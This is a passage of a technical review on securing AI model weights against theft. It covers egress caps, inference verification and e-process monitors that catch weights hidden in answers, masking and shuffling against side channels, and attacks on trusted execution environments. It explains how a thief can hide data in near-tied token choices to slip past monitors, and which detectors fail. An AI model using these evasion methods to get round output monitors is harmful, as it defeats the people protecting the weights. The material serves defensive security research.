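Anthropic introduced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them as more unusual and experimental than the company's other new security measures. Anthropic said that building them had required it to learn how data flows out of its systems, which helped it detect intrusions. It expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to send out the weights before being detected. It also saw the controls as preparation for possibly moving weights to networks with no outside connection.

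Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists egress controls first among its notable protections for weights and says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Neither this report nor the 2025 document gives the permitted rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many days the controls would add. Both also exclude state attackers with advanced methods from the threats that this level of security is meant to stop. Brown and colleagues model the thief as an advanced persistent threat, a well-resourced intruder who stays hidden for months, and the 2025 document explicitly excludes such attackers.

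## Can weights hidden in a model's answers be detected?

An attacker who hides weights in ordinary answers can stay under any workable cap on outgoing traffic by sending them slowly. At many points in a sentence, several next words are acceptable, so an attacker with access to the server can alter some of the model's word choices to encode data for an accomplice posing as a customer. To detect this, the defender has to distinguish altered answers from unaltered ones.

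### Filters that examine only the text

Simple filters look for patterns that don't belong in an answer, such as long strings of random characters. A perplexity filter is more general because it runs a small language model over the outgoing text and flags anything to which the model assigns a low probability. In principle, each token from a vocabulary of 200,000 could carry 17.6 bits of stolen data, but the resulting text would be gibberish and the filter would catch it.

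Such a filter can be useful even if it is often wrong. Even if a company let through 100 megabytes of flagged text a day, a thief relying on that allowance would need 20,000 days to send 2 terabytes.

A more careful intruder chooses only among words to which the model assigns a high probability. The filter measures how unpredictable a text is, but it can't distinguish unpredictability that came from chance from unpredictability that came from the weights. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that, if ordinary cryptography is secure, messages can be hidden so that no efficient test of the text will detect them, though the hiding method may be slow.

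Using the protected model itself as the filter doesn't solve the problem. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tried to detect servers secretly running a degraded copy of Llama 3.1 8B by measuring how improbable their text was under the proper model. A dishonest server could defeat this by adjusting its temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, until the average improbability of its text matched the honest value. The detector then did little better than chance.

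### Recomputing an answer from its seed

Inference verification tests something narrower than whether a word is plausible. It tests whether an honest server would have chosen that particular word.

The random numbers used to choose a model's tokens come from a generator that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Many servers add one of these numbers, the noise, to each token's logit and send the token with the highest total. Anyone who knows the logits and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have sent.

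To use this, a gateway between the server and its customers records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate trusted machine, the verifier, picks some of these records at random and runs the same model on the prompt and answer together. One pass gives the logits at every position. Each position's logits are based on the tokens the customer received, so an early mismatch doesn't spoil later comparisons. The verifier then regenerates the noise from the seed, works out which token the model should have chosen at each position, and compares it with the one in the record.

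Take a model choosing between three tokens, with the noise from two different seeds:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise, seed A | Total | Noise, seed B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2.0 | 55% | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| warm | 1.5 | 33% | 0.90 | 2.40 | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| cold | 0.5 | 12% | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

With seed A, an honest server sends "warm". If the record contains "sunny" instead, the verifier finds a gap of 0.30 between the expected total and the recorded token's total. If it contains "cold", the gap is 1.60. A perplexity filter would accept "sunny" more readily than "warm", because "sunny" is more likely when the seed is unknown.

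With seed B, the expected token is "sunny", but "warm" is only 0.01 behind. Suppose the server's chip calculated the logits as 1.99 and 1.51. The totals would then be 2.29 for "sunny" and 2.30 for "warm", and the server would send "warm" without any tampering. The verifier can't distinguish this from a deliberate swap, so an intruder can choose either word here without raising suspicion. With seed A, a difference of 0.01 in each logit doesn't change the token, so the intruder doesn't have this choice.

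Small differences like these arise because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no random noise, produced 80 different answers. In their own tests, however, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between server and verifier, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates.

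Software that always adds in the same order can remove the differences on identical hardware, but one demonstration made inference about 60% slower.

### An upper limit on what an intruder can hide

In November 2025, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues used this near-determinism to limit theft. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) built on their scheme in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*.

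Rinberg's team describe the theft as a game. The intruder receives a random string of bits, which stands in for the compressed weights, and writes an answer. A warden who knows the seed flags the answer or lets it through. The intruder wins if the answer gets through and the accomplice can reconstruct the whole string. A good warden rarely flags honest answers and leaves the intruder little more chance of winning than guessing would.

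The limit comes from the number of answers the warden would accept. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the warden would accept either of two tokens at two of the positions and only one token at each of the other eight. Only four answers can pass, so the intruder can send at most two bits, whatever the method. This holds even if the accomplice knows the seed and has an exact copy of the model's probabilities.

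The limit is tighter if the accomplice doesn't know the seed and the noise for each token depends on the words already sent. If about 2% of positions offer a choice between two options, the intruder can send little more than 0.02 bits per token. Rinberg's team give another formula for a stricter arrangement, but it probably contains a mistake, because the same numbers produce a weaker limit of 0.86 bits. They also warn that an intruder might find prompts that produce more near-ties than usual.

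To measure the limit on real models, they labelled each token "safe" if rounding could plausibly explain it, "suspicious" if rounding could not explain it but it was among the model's few highest-scoring choices before the noise was added, and "dangerous" if it failed both tests. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 chatbot prompts, using four open models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the hidden capacity fell below 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, so a theft that would have taken one day at full capacity would take more than 200 days.

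That maximum is about 17 bits per token, so 0.5% is about 0.09 bits. But an intruder who wants readable text could never use all 17 bits. The compression tests in the previous section suggest that chat text has room for roughly 1.5 bits per token. For an intruder who already stays within that limit, the slowdown is about 17 times rather than 200. It could be greater, because 0.09 bits is an upper limit that a real intruder might not reach.

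The false-positive rate for this result is 0.01%, so the verifier wrongly labels about one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous. Later tests give a similar figure. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues labelled honest text from Llama-3.2-3B, 98.4% of simulated runs of 250 answers contained a token labelled dangerous. Each run was drawn at random, with replacement, from the same 250 answers, so about four of those answers must have contained such a token, or roughly one token in 13,000. For the other three models, every run contained one, so their rates were probably at least as high.

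### Watching for months without constant false alarms

At a rate of one in 10,000, 250 answers containing 70,000 tokens would produce about seven false alarms. Rinberg's team let each company decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the simplest policy, an alarm at the first dangerous token. It went off in nearly every honest run and missed every attack by an intruder who couldn't see the seed. That intruder picked only high-scoring tokens, which the scheme labels suspicious at worst. The 0.5% limit depends on suspicious tokens staying as rare as they are in honest text, so a company that ignores them loses the limit's protection.

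Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead propose an e-process, which works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of evidence and, after each answer, bets that the server is producing more unexplained mismatches than an honest one would. If the server is honest, the bets are fair or slightly unfavourable, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. A theorem from 1939 guarantees that the evidence then has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, no matter how long the monitoring continues.

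For example, suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch with a wide gap. The monitor could multiply its evidence by 5.5 after each such answer and by 0.5 after any other. For an honest server, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. If an intruder causes a wide mismatch in every second answer, the evidence grows by a factor of 2.75 every two answers and passes 200 within 12 answers. The real monitor sets the size of each bet from earlier answers, and bets nothing while the mismatch rate looks normal. It also runs seven versions of the test with different gap sizes and averages them, because counting mismatches is of little use when between 41% and 87% of honest answers contain at least one.

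The monitor learns the honest rates from a trusted period beforehand. Adding a 0.5% chance that this calibration is wrong brings the total risk of any false alarm to 1%. The guarantee assumes that customers' prompts, the model and the hardware stay the same afterwards. It is also of little use if the intruder was already on the server during the trusted period.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an intruder who doesn't know the seed, and one who does and alters words only where the totals are nearly tied. They set the second intruder to leak at three different rates. Each test used 1,000 simulated runs of 250 answers:

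| Model | No seed: hidden bits per token | No seed: median answers before alarm | With seed: hidden bits per token | With seed: runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

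The monitor detected the intruder without the seed in every run and never raised a false alarm. The runs reshuffle the same 250 answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be. The intruder with the seed escaped detection on Qwen3-30B-A3B at every rate tested, and almost always on OLMoE-1B-7B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which a tiny rounding difference may send a token to a different part of the network. Their honest answers contained three to four times as many mismatched tokens as the other two models' answers, which makes an intruder harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause.

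Some of these failures may come from the small calibration set. The monitor estimates honest mismatch rates from only 125 answers and, to be safe, allows for true rates higher than those observed. For a kind of mismatch that never appeared in those 125 answers, it still has to allow for a rate of up to 5.6%. With 12,500 answers and still no such mismatch, the allowance would fall to 0.06%, and the monitor could detect much rarer events.

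Slow leaks matter much more for small secrets than for large models. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the 259-gigabyte compressed model from the earlier sections would take about 68 trillion tokens, nearly ten times the text Alibaba used to train Qwen2. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers. A thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the key to decrypt it.

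### Fingerprints and cryptographic proofs

Karvonen and colleagues developed the same token comparison to let customers check that a provider is running the open model it advertises. From 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly detect a model rounded to 4 bits. Subtler changes, such as rounding only the model's stored working values to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, pooling honest results from different types of GPU hid the smallest changes tested, but combining the scores differently made them detectable again.

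*DiFR* also tested fingerprints, short summaries of the numbers inside the network that the server produces along with its answer. Its version needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit rounding. An earlier method, *TOPLOC*, takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Fingerprints are more sensitive than token comparison, but they don't protect against hidden messages because they show only that the right model processed the text. An intruder can write any text, run it through the right model and get a perfect fingerprint.

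A cryptographic proof would be stronger than recomputing the answers. The server would produce a certificate that it had carried out the stated calculation, which anyone could check without repeating the work. If the proof covered the choice of words as well as the logits, an intruder couldn't disguise hidden data as rounding differences. The checker also wouldn't need the weights, whereas a verifier that recomputes answers holds another copy that someone could steal.

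Such proofs are too slow to be practical for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from LLaMA-2-7B. Another takes 803 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. The second system also takes 986 seconds to make a cryptographic commitment. Karvonen and colleagues count that time again for every token, although a commitment to unchanging weights should be needed only once. These figures date from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems may be faster, but practical use would require a speedup of many orders of magnitude.

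### Running costs and trust in the verifier

Recomputing a finished answer in one pass is three to five times as fast as generating it, so checking every answer would add roughly 20% to 33% to the computing bill. A company can check a random sample instead. If 1% of answers carry detectable hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. Rinberg's team estimate that one verification GPU for every 200,000 inference GPUs would be enough to catch a theft.

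Checking only a sample of answers delays the alarm, but too little data leaks in the meantime to matter for a large model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the intruder without the seed triggered an alarm after a median of 14 checked answers. If the verifier checked one answer in 10,000, about 140,000 answers would go out before the alarm, carrying about 0.6 megabytes of hidden data. This assumes that the intruder alters every answer. Altering only a few would weaken the evidence but also slow the theft.

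The verifier is useful only if the intruder can't reach it, because an intruder who controlled it could approve any answer. An intruder who could predict which answers it would check could hide weights in the others. The records have to be complete and impossible to alter. The gateway, not the inference server, has to supply the seeds, because an intruder who chose them could pick ones that suited the hidden message, and every answer would pass. Keeping the seed secret from the server is even harder, because the server normally needs it to choose words. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest moving that step to an isolated machine, but don't assume the seed would stay secret after a complete takeover.

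The verifier is easier to protect than the inference server because it can run slowly and needs to send out little more than a verdict. However, a verdict that arrives after the customer has the answer can only trigger an investigation. Holding answers back until they pass would prevent the leaks that the verifier can detect, but it would require checking every answer and making customers wait.

None of these experiments covered speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model proposes words for the large one to check. They also tested only text. A service that sends pictures, speech or video would need its own way to recompute them. Checking answers also does not reveal data hidden in the timing of replies, weights copied through a developer's account, or the theft of a drive.

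Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of all three studies, and Karvonen of two, so they are not independent confirmations of one another.

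## Which hardware protections keep weights secret?

Traffic caps and answer checks deal with an intruder who can already read the weights. Other protections try to stop attackers from reading or measuring the weights by changing how a chip calculates, what it sends to memory or who can inspect it. Each hides something different, so a device that resists a probe may still leak information to someone watching its memory traffic.

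### Splitting values into random shares

Correlation power analysis works because the attacker can predict the numbers inside the chip for each guess at a weight. Masking makes those numbers unpredictable by splitting a value into random parts, called shares, and calculating with each part separately. To process the number 23, the chip might draw the random number 90 and work with 90 and −67. On the next run it might work with 12 and 11.

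A chip can multiply both shares by an unsplit number. Three times 90 is 270 and three times −67 is −201, which add up to 69, or 3 × 23. This takes about twice the work. If the chip splits both factors, the work doubles again. Multiplying 23 by 5, with 5 split into 40 and −35, takes four products (3,600, −3,150, −2,680 and 2,345), which add up to 115.

An attacker can respond with a second-order attack, which combines the signals from both shares. More shares make this harder, but three shares per factor require nine products and four require sixteen, as Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues explain in *Bake It Till You Make It* (2024). The chip also needs fresh random numbers to combine the products safely.

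ReLU poses a different problem because the chip has to know whether the total of the shares is positive, but adding them would expose the value. One share alone doesn't determine the sign. For example, the shares 90 and −67 have a positive total, but 90 and −113 have a negative one. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) solves this by working out the sign one binary digit at a time, in 19 steps that each use a new random bit.

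MaskedNet was the first masked design for neural networks. It runs a small digit classifier, whose weights are all +1 or −1, on an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits). An attack succeeded after 200 traces with the random numbers switched off but failed after 100,000 with them on. A second-order attack on the masked design needed about 3,700 traces. Dubey and colleagues point out that their board produced unusually little noise and that real devices would be harder to measure. Masking raised the time per picture from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, a factor of 2.3, and used 2.7 times as many of the chip's basic logic blocks. The paper's abstract appears to swap these figures, giving 2.8 for time and 2.3 for area.

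MaskedNet also reports a leak that ciphers do not have. Cipher arithmetic usually wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so a share can be equally likely to take any value. Ordinary subtraction produces a sign that depends on the input. If the input and the random number subtracted from it both lie between 0 and 255, the difference is positive about 75% of the time for inputs above 128 and about 25% of the time for inputs below. MaskedNet handles the sign in circuits designed to draw constant power, but about 40,000 power traces were still enough to detect it.

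Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *BoMaNet*, removed this weak point by masking every operation, bit by bit. They found no first-order leak in 2 million traces. The masked version takes 5.9 times the chip area of the unprotected design but only 3.5% more time. The increase in time is small partly because the unprotected design was already slow. It did its additions one after another and needed 2.8 million cycles per picture, almost 900 times as many as MaskedNet's.

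Other masked designs make different trade-offs. One adds 64% to the chip area but uses 5.5 times the energy, according to *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023). General-purpose processors fare worse. *BlackJack* (2023) cites a masked one that is 141 times slower. Such overheads might be acceptable for a small classifier in a valuable product, but hardly for a large language model.

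Masking also depends on the signals from the shares being independent, and heat can break that independence. ModuloNET, a later design from Dubey's group, uses wrap-around arithmetic. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) reports that the design passed tests with up to 1 million traces. Mehta and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description, because the original was not available, and warmed the chip using only the memory that stores the user's inputs. The hot chip leaked, and they extracted secret weights. An attacker could therefore weaken the masking without attaching a heater, though the experiment tested only a reconstruction.

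### Shuffling the order of operations

Shuffling randomises the order in which the chip processes numbers, without changing the numbers. If a unit performs 100 multiplications in a new random order each time, the one the attacker wants falls at a given moment in only one run out of 100. The correlation shrinks about a hundredfold, so the attack needs about 10,000 times as many traces. Adding up the signal over all 100 moments can reduce this to about 100 times as many. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 47 million measurements for a shuffled network with layers of just 15, 10 and 10 units.

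The software that picked the random order also leaked information. It used a division whose power trace revealed which items had changed places, so attackers could put the pieces of each trace back in order. Puškáč and colleagues replaced the division and masked the values involved, and their attack on a small protected network then failed. The repair adds between 0.49% (for a layer of 1,000 units) and 4% to the running time of the earlier shuffle, and needs extra memory twice the size of the largest layer.

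Shuffling in a dedicated circuit avoids the leaks that come from shuffling in software. *BlackJack* reports that this adds 0.56% to the running time and 2.46% to the area of a small processor chip. That is much less overhead than masking adds, but it only helps people designing a new chip.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, add that shuffling assumes the chip does one multiplication after another, while GPUs and Google's TPUs do many at once. They wanted to protect the Edge TPU, a small accelerator already on sale, whose hardware nobody can change. They train several versions of each layer that work equally well but have different weights, then pick one at random for every run. A ten-layer network with three versions per layer has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

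That number overstates the protection, because an attacker who works layer by layer faces only three versions at a time. The measured benefit comes from the extra variation in the signal. Kurian and colleagues ran a standard leak test, which compares traces for a fixed input with traces for random inputs. With the defence in place, the difference fell below the usual detection threshold for most of a network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. Model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions.

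Random skipping has worked less well. MACPruning, a 2025 defence, marks some input pixels as important and randomly skips others, which shifts the traces and spoils the attacker's predictions. Its designers expected the number of traces needed for an attack to grow exponentially. But in *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) showed that skipped, optional and important multiplications each leave a recognisable pattern in the trace. They extracted the parts of the traces showing important multiplications, aligned them and ran the usual attack. Among the first eight weights of each first-layer unit, they recovered 96% of the important ones. They argue that hiding the patterns would not make the scheme secure, because every run still uses the important pixels.

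### Timing and shielding

Programs often compute ReLU by checking whether a number is positive and then following one of two paths, which can take different amounts of time. *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions* (2024) notes that a fixed circuit avoids this. In software, random delays add 2.8% to 11% overhead for a layer of 4,096 units, but *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) found that delays alone do not fully stop a prepared attacker from telling activation functions apart. Its alternative makes ReLU and four smoother functions take exactly 108 cycles for every input tested. Power use still varies with the numbers being processed, even when the timing is equal.

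A metal enclosure can block radio emissions like those Horvath and colleagues picked up a metre from a graphics card. It protects much less against someone who owns the device and can open it, as in the BarraCUDA attack.

A chip can instead detect tampering. AMD has announced processors with a second layer of silicon, full of sensors, bonded to the back of the main one. If anyone removes the layer, the chip will not start. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". The chips are for defence systems, networking and industrial equipment, so they will not protect existing data-centre GPUs.

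### What memory encryption leaves visible

A chip that keeps its weights in separate memory can encrypt them when it writes them there and decrypt them when it reads them back. This hides the contents but not the pattern of memory accesses, which is enough for the attacks described earlier that infer layer sizes or exploit zero pruning.

Encrypted data can leak information too. Fast memory encryption often turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the value but can tell when it changes and when an earlier value returns. HyperTheft used such changes to recover weights.

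The leak from zero pruning is the easiest of these to close, because the chip can send the same amount of data whatever the values are. In the earlier example, 1,000 outputs with 600 zeros took 7,400 bits. Sending all 1,000 at 16 bits each takes 16,000 bits, which more than doubles the traffic for that layer. Hiding a layer's size requires padding. To make a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 units look like one with 1,000 units, the chip has to fetch 500,000 dummy weights as well as the 500,000 real ones.

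Oblivious memory access hides the addresses themselves. A well-known design stores data in a tree and, for every request, reads and rewrites a whole path from the root to a randomly chosen leaf. It then moves the requested block to a new random path, so two requests for the same block look unrelated. If the tree holds about a million blocks, four to a node, each path has 21 nodes, so the chip must read 84 blocks and write 84 to fetch one. If memory speed were the bottleneck, a language model producing 50 tokens a second would slow to about one every three seconds.

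Most networks have little reason to accept the overhead of oblivious access to protect their weights, since the addresses normally reveal only the architecture. Oblivious access makes more sense where the addresses depend on the data, as in a mixture-of-experts model, and can reveal something about a customer's input. Small networks that fit entirely on the chip, such as BoMaNet, avoid the problem.

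### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area in which the processor runs a program and encrypts whatever the program keeps in memory. The machine's operating system and owner are not supposed to be able to read this area. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia offers a similar mode, Confidential Computing, for its data-centre GPUs.

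TEEs also provide attestation, a signed proof of which software is running. A developer running a secret model on a rented server can send the weights encrypted. The processor computes a hash of the program in the protected area and signs it with a key that only genuine chips should have. If the signature is valid and the program is the expected one, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights.

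A TEE prevents the operating system, the cloud company's administrators and other customers from simply copying the weights file. On a GPU, it also encrypts the connection to the main processor, where the Hermes attack intercepted unencrypted data. It does not rule out the thief in Brown and colleagues' scenario, because an intruder who exploits a flaw in the inference program ends up inside the protected area.

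Benchmarks of language models on Nvidia's H100 have generally found that these protections slow them by less than 10%. Much of the delay comes from encrypting transfers between the processor and the GPU. Long calculations on large models slow down least, because a server loads the weights once and then exchanges only small amounts of text.

### Attacks on the protected area

Three attacks showed in autumn 2025 that somebody with access to a server's memory modules could get past these protections. WireTap obtained an attestation key from Intel's SGX, and Battering RAM defeated the memory encryption of both SGX and SEV-SNP, but both worked on the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the threat to current servers with DDR5. Several attacks followed in 2026:

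| Attack | Published | Access needed | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the server's software and firmware | Memory and attestation of AMD SEV-SNP |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the server's software | Memory and attestation of AMD SEV-SNP |
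| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Memory and attestation of Intel TDX; more limited effects on AMD SEV-SNP |

The TEE.fail attack reads the encrypted traffic between processor and memory with equipment that costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Most seriously, it can extract attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can forge proof that a program is running in a protected area. A developer who trusted that proof would hand over the key that decrypts the weights.

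The researchers used the stolen keys to run GPU programs without protection while passing Nvidia's checks. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of the attack as defeating the protections of all three chipmakers. That description is right about the outcome, but TEE.fail defeated Nvidia's protection without reading the GPU's memory, because that protection relies on the main processor's attestation.

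The Fabricked attack needs no physical access. AMD's security processor sets up a table of who may use each part of memory, but its writes travel over an internal network that the server's firmware helps to configure. Malicious firmware can misdirect those writes, so the table is never properly filled in, but the chip reports no error. The server's owner can then read protected memory or forge attestations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time and AMD has issued firmware updates for three generations of processor. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a second way to corrupt the same internal network, with similar results.

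The DDRop attack works because the processor can decrypt what it reads from memory but cannot check that the data is the latest version. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel TDX, this gave them control of a protected virtual machine. The board costs less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and no simple software update can fix the weakness. Intel and AMD accepted the findings but replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks.

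That reply is reasonable for a company that runs its own guarded data centre, where few people can reach the memory modules. It doesn't help a developer who installs a secret model on a customer's premises, since the customer has unlimited physical access to the hardware. For a developer who rents servers, software attacks are a greater threat, since a dishonest cloud company could carry them out on many machines at once, but firmware updates can fix them.

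Even when nobody has stolen a key, attestation is also limited because it identifies the software but not the particular machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showing that an attacker could let a client check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation proof to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer who sent weights over such a connection could be encrypting them in a way that lets the thief read them. Affected products include the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

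### Models split between protected and open hardware

Phones and other small devices have protected areas too, but these usually have little memory and no access to the GPU, so running a whole network inside one would be slow. Many schemes keep a few layers inside and leave the rest outside, sometimes obfuscated.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (2024) tested schemes that hide only some of a model's layers in protected hardware and found them much weaker than their designers had believed. Most private models start from a public one, so an attacker can combine the exposed layers with the public version of the hidden ones and retrain the result on a modest amount of data. Choosing different layers to hide was not a reliable fix, because the best choice varied between models and tasks. The paper proposed deciding on the split before training, so that the public model stays outside unchanged and everything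 learned from private data goes into small additions that never leave the protected area.

Disguising the exposed weights also failed. Disguises that need little computation multiply each row of a weight matrix by a secret factor or reorder the rows, and the protected area undoes the effect on the results. *Game of Arrows* (2025) showed that these changes preserve each row's direction. Suppose a public model has the row (3, 4), private training changes it to (3.2, 3.9), and the disguise multiplies it by 10. The exposed row, (32, 39), still points almost the same way as (3, 4), so an attacker can match the two. Scaling it back to the length of the public row gives about (3.17, 3.87), which is much closer to the private row than the public one is. The paper also proposed a stronger disguise that changes the directions.

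*Amulet* (2025) uses random matrices to mix the values that the open hardware processes. The protected area can reverse this mixing after a multiplication, but mixing values before a ReLU changes the result. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, while ReLU(3 − 2) is 1. Before each ReLU, *Amulet* therefore replaces the mixing with a random reordering of the values, which it also copies and multiplies by secret positive factors. ReLU still works correctly on reordered and rescaled values, so the open hardware can apply it and then restore the original mixing, although the copies add computation. This step hides intermediate values rather than weights, but reordering and rescaling failed to disguise weights in earlier schemes. It would be sensible to wait until independent researchers have tried to attack *Amulet* before trusting it with a valuable model.

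## Can weights be made harder to copy or easier to trace?

A company can also change the weights before putting them on a server. Brown and colleagues tried making them harder to compress, rearranging them repeatedly so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, and hiding a code in them that records where a copy came from.

### Training weights to resist compression

If two rows of a weight matrix are correlated, a thief can compress them by storing one row and describing the other by its differences. To make the weights harder to compress, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with its normal training objective plus a penalty on correlated rows. The penalty is the sum of the squared covariances between each pair of rows.

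The covariance of two rows is calculated by subtracting each row's average from its entries, multiplying the rows entry by entry, adding the products and dividing by one less than the number of columns. Two identical rows of (1, −1, 1, −1) have a covariance of 4/3. If training changes the second row to (1, 1, −1, −1), the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the covariance and the penalty are both zero.

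After 100 million tokens of training, the model was 3% to 10% harder to compress, with the most consistent gains at low bit counts. If the compressed file were also 3% to 10% larger, the 188-day theft described earlier would take 6 to 19 days longer. Brown and colleagues measured the error in the compressed weights but did not test whether a repaired copy would perform worse.

A much larger gain is unlikely. At about one bit per weight, Mei and colleagues measured errors at or only slightly below the theoretical minimum for independent weights, so real weights seem to have few patterns left to remove.

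The thief can also look for a version of the model that is easier to compress. In *GaugeQuant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) trained rotations that spread out extreme values without changing the model's output. With 4-bit weights, this reduced the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B from 11.16 to 5.45, though they measured it on a single passage of 2,048 tokens. Some of the rotations add computation whenever the model runs, which would matter little to a thief.

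### Changing the weights without changing the output

Buck Shlegeris suggested in 2023 that a defender could keep replacing the weights with equivalent ones. A thief who can send only a little data at a time would then collect pieces of many different versions. Attention layers allow this because, as explained earlier, only the product of the query and key matrices matters. In this small example, the defender rotates both matrices by 90 degrees overnight:

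| | Query matrix (rows) | Key matrix (rows) | Product (rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (2, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 3) | (3, 3), (1, 3) |
| Tuesday | (−1, 2), (−1, 0) | (−1, −3), (1, 0) | (3, 3), (1, 3) |

The top-left entry of the product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 on Monday and (−1) × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 3 on Tuesday. The rotation cancels out in the other entries too.

Suppose a thief copies the first column of the query matrix on Monday and the second on Tuesday. Both columns are (2, 0), so the combined matrix has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). Multiplying it by Monday's key matrix gives (4, 6) and (0, 0), which is wrong.

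But a thief who copies both matrices on the same day can calculate their product, which never changes, and split it into two matrices in a standard way. The simplest split is a query matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a key matrix with rows (3, 3) and (1, 3). Monday's and Tuesday's copies both give this pair. For the larger, thinner matrices of a real model, the thief can use the singular value decomposition.

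Brown and colleagues tested a version of this realignment on one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They inserted the realigned layer into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained only the rotations that connected it to the rest of the model. The layer worked after tens of training steps. Realigning every layer and relearning the whole model at once was much harder, so they suggest recovering the layers one at a time. They conclude that the defence is not enough by itself.

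The whole-model result may exaggerate the thief's difficulty. The changes to a query matrix and its key matrix cancel inside the layer, so a pair copied at the same moment works with layers copied on other days. A pair of 4,096 by 128 matrices holds about a million weights. At 1.15 bits per weight and the text-only rate of 4.8 billion hidden bits a day, the thief could send the pair in about 22 seconds, so the defender would have to change the weights more often than every 22 seconds. A thief who could keep one compressed snapshot on the server would not be affected by the changes.

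A defender could make realignment harder by also rotating the values that pass between layers, since this changes all the layers together. Choi's *Secret Coordinates* studies secret transformations of this kind as a way to stop people from editing openly released models. These transformations can obstruct edits that depend on particular units or attention heads, but someone can still retrain the whole model or try to recover the secret by aligning the weights with a related public model.

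In many current models, including Qwen2.5, the defender has fewer ways to change the query and key matrices. These models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rotation comes between the two matrices, so most changes to them no longer cancel. Bento and Seabra explain that the defender can only rotate each pair separately, so a head of width 128 allows 64 independent angles instead of 8,128. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves exactly which changes preserve the output. The value and output matrices, which also act through their product, still allow any invertible change.

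Brown and colleagues also tried adding noise to the weights to disrupt the realignment. This increased the reconstruction error by nearly 50% and reduced the model's MMLU score by 6%, but they expect that a sophisticated thief could filter out such simple noise.

### A code that records where the copy came from

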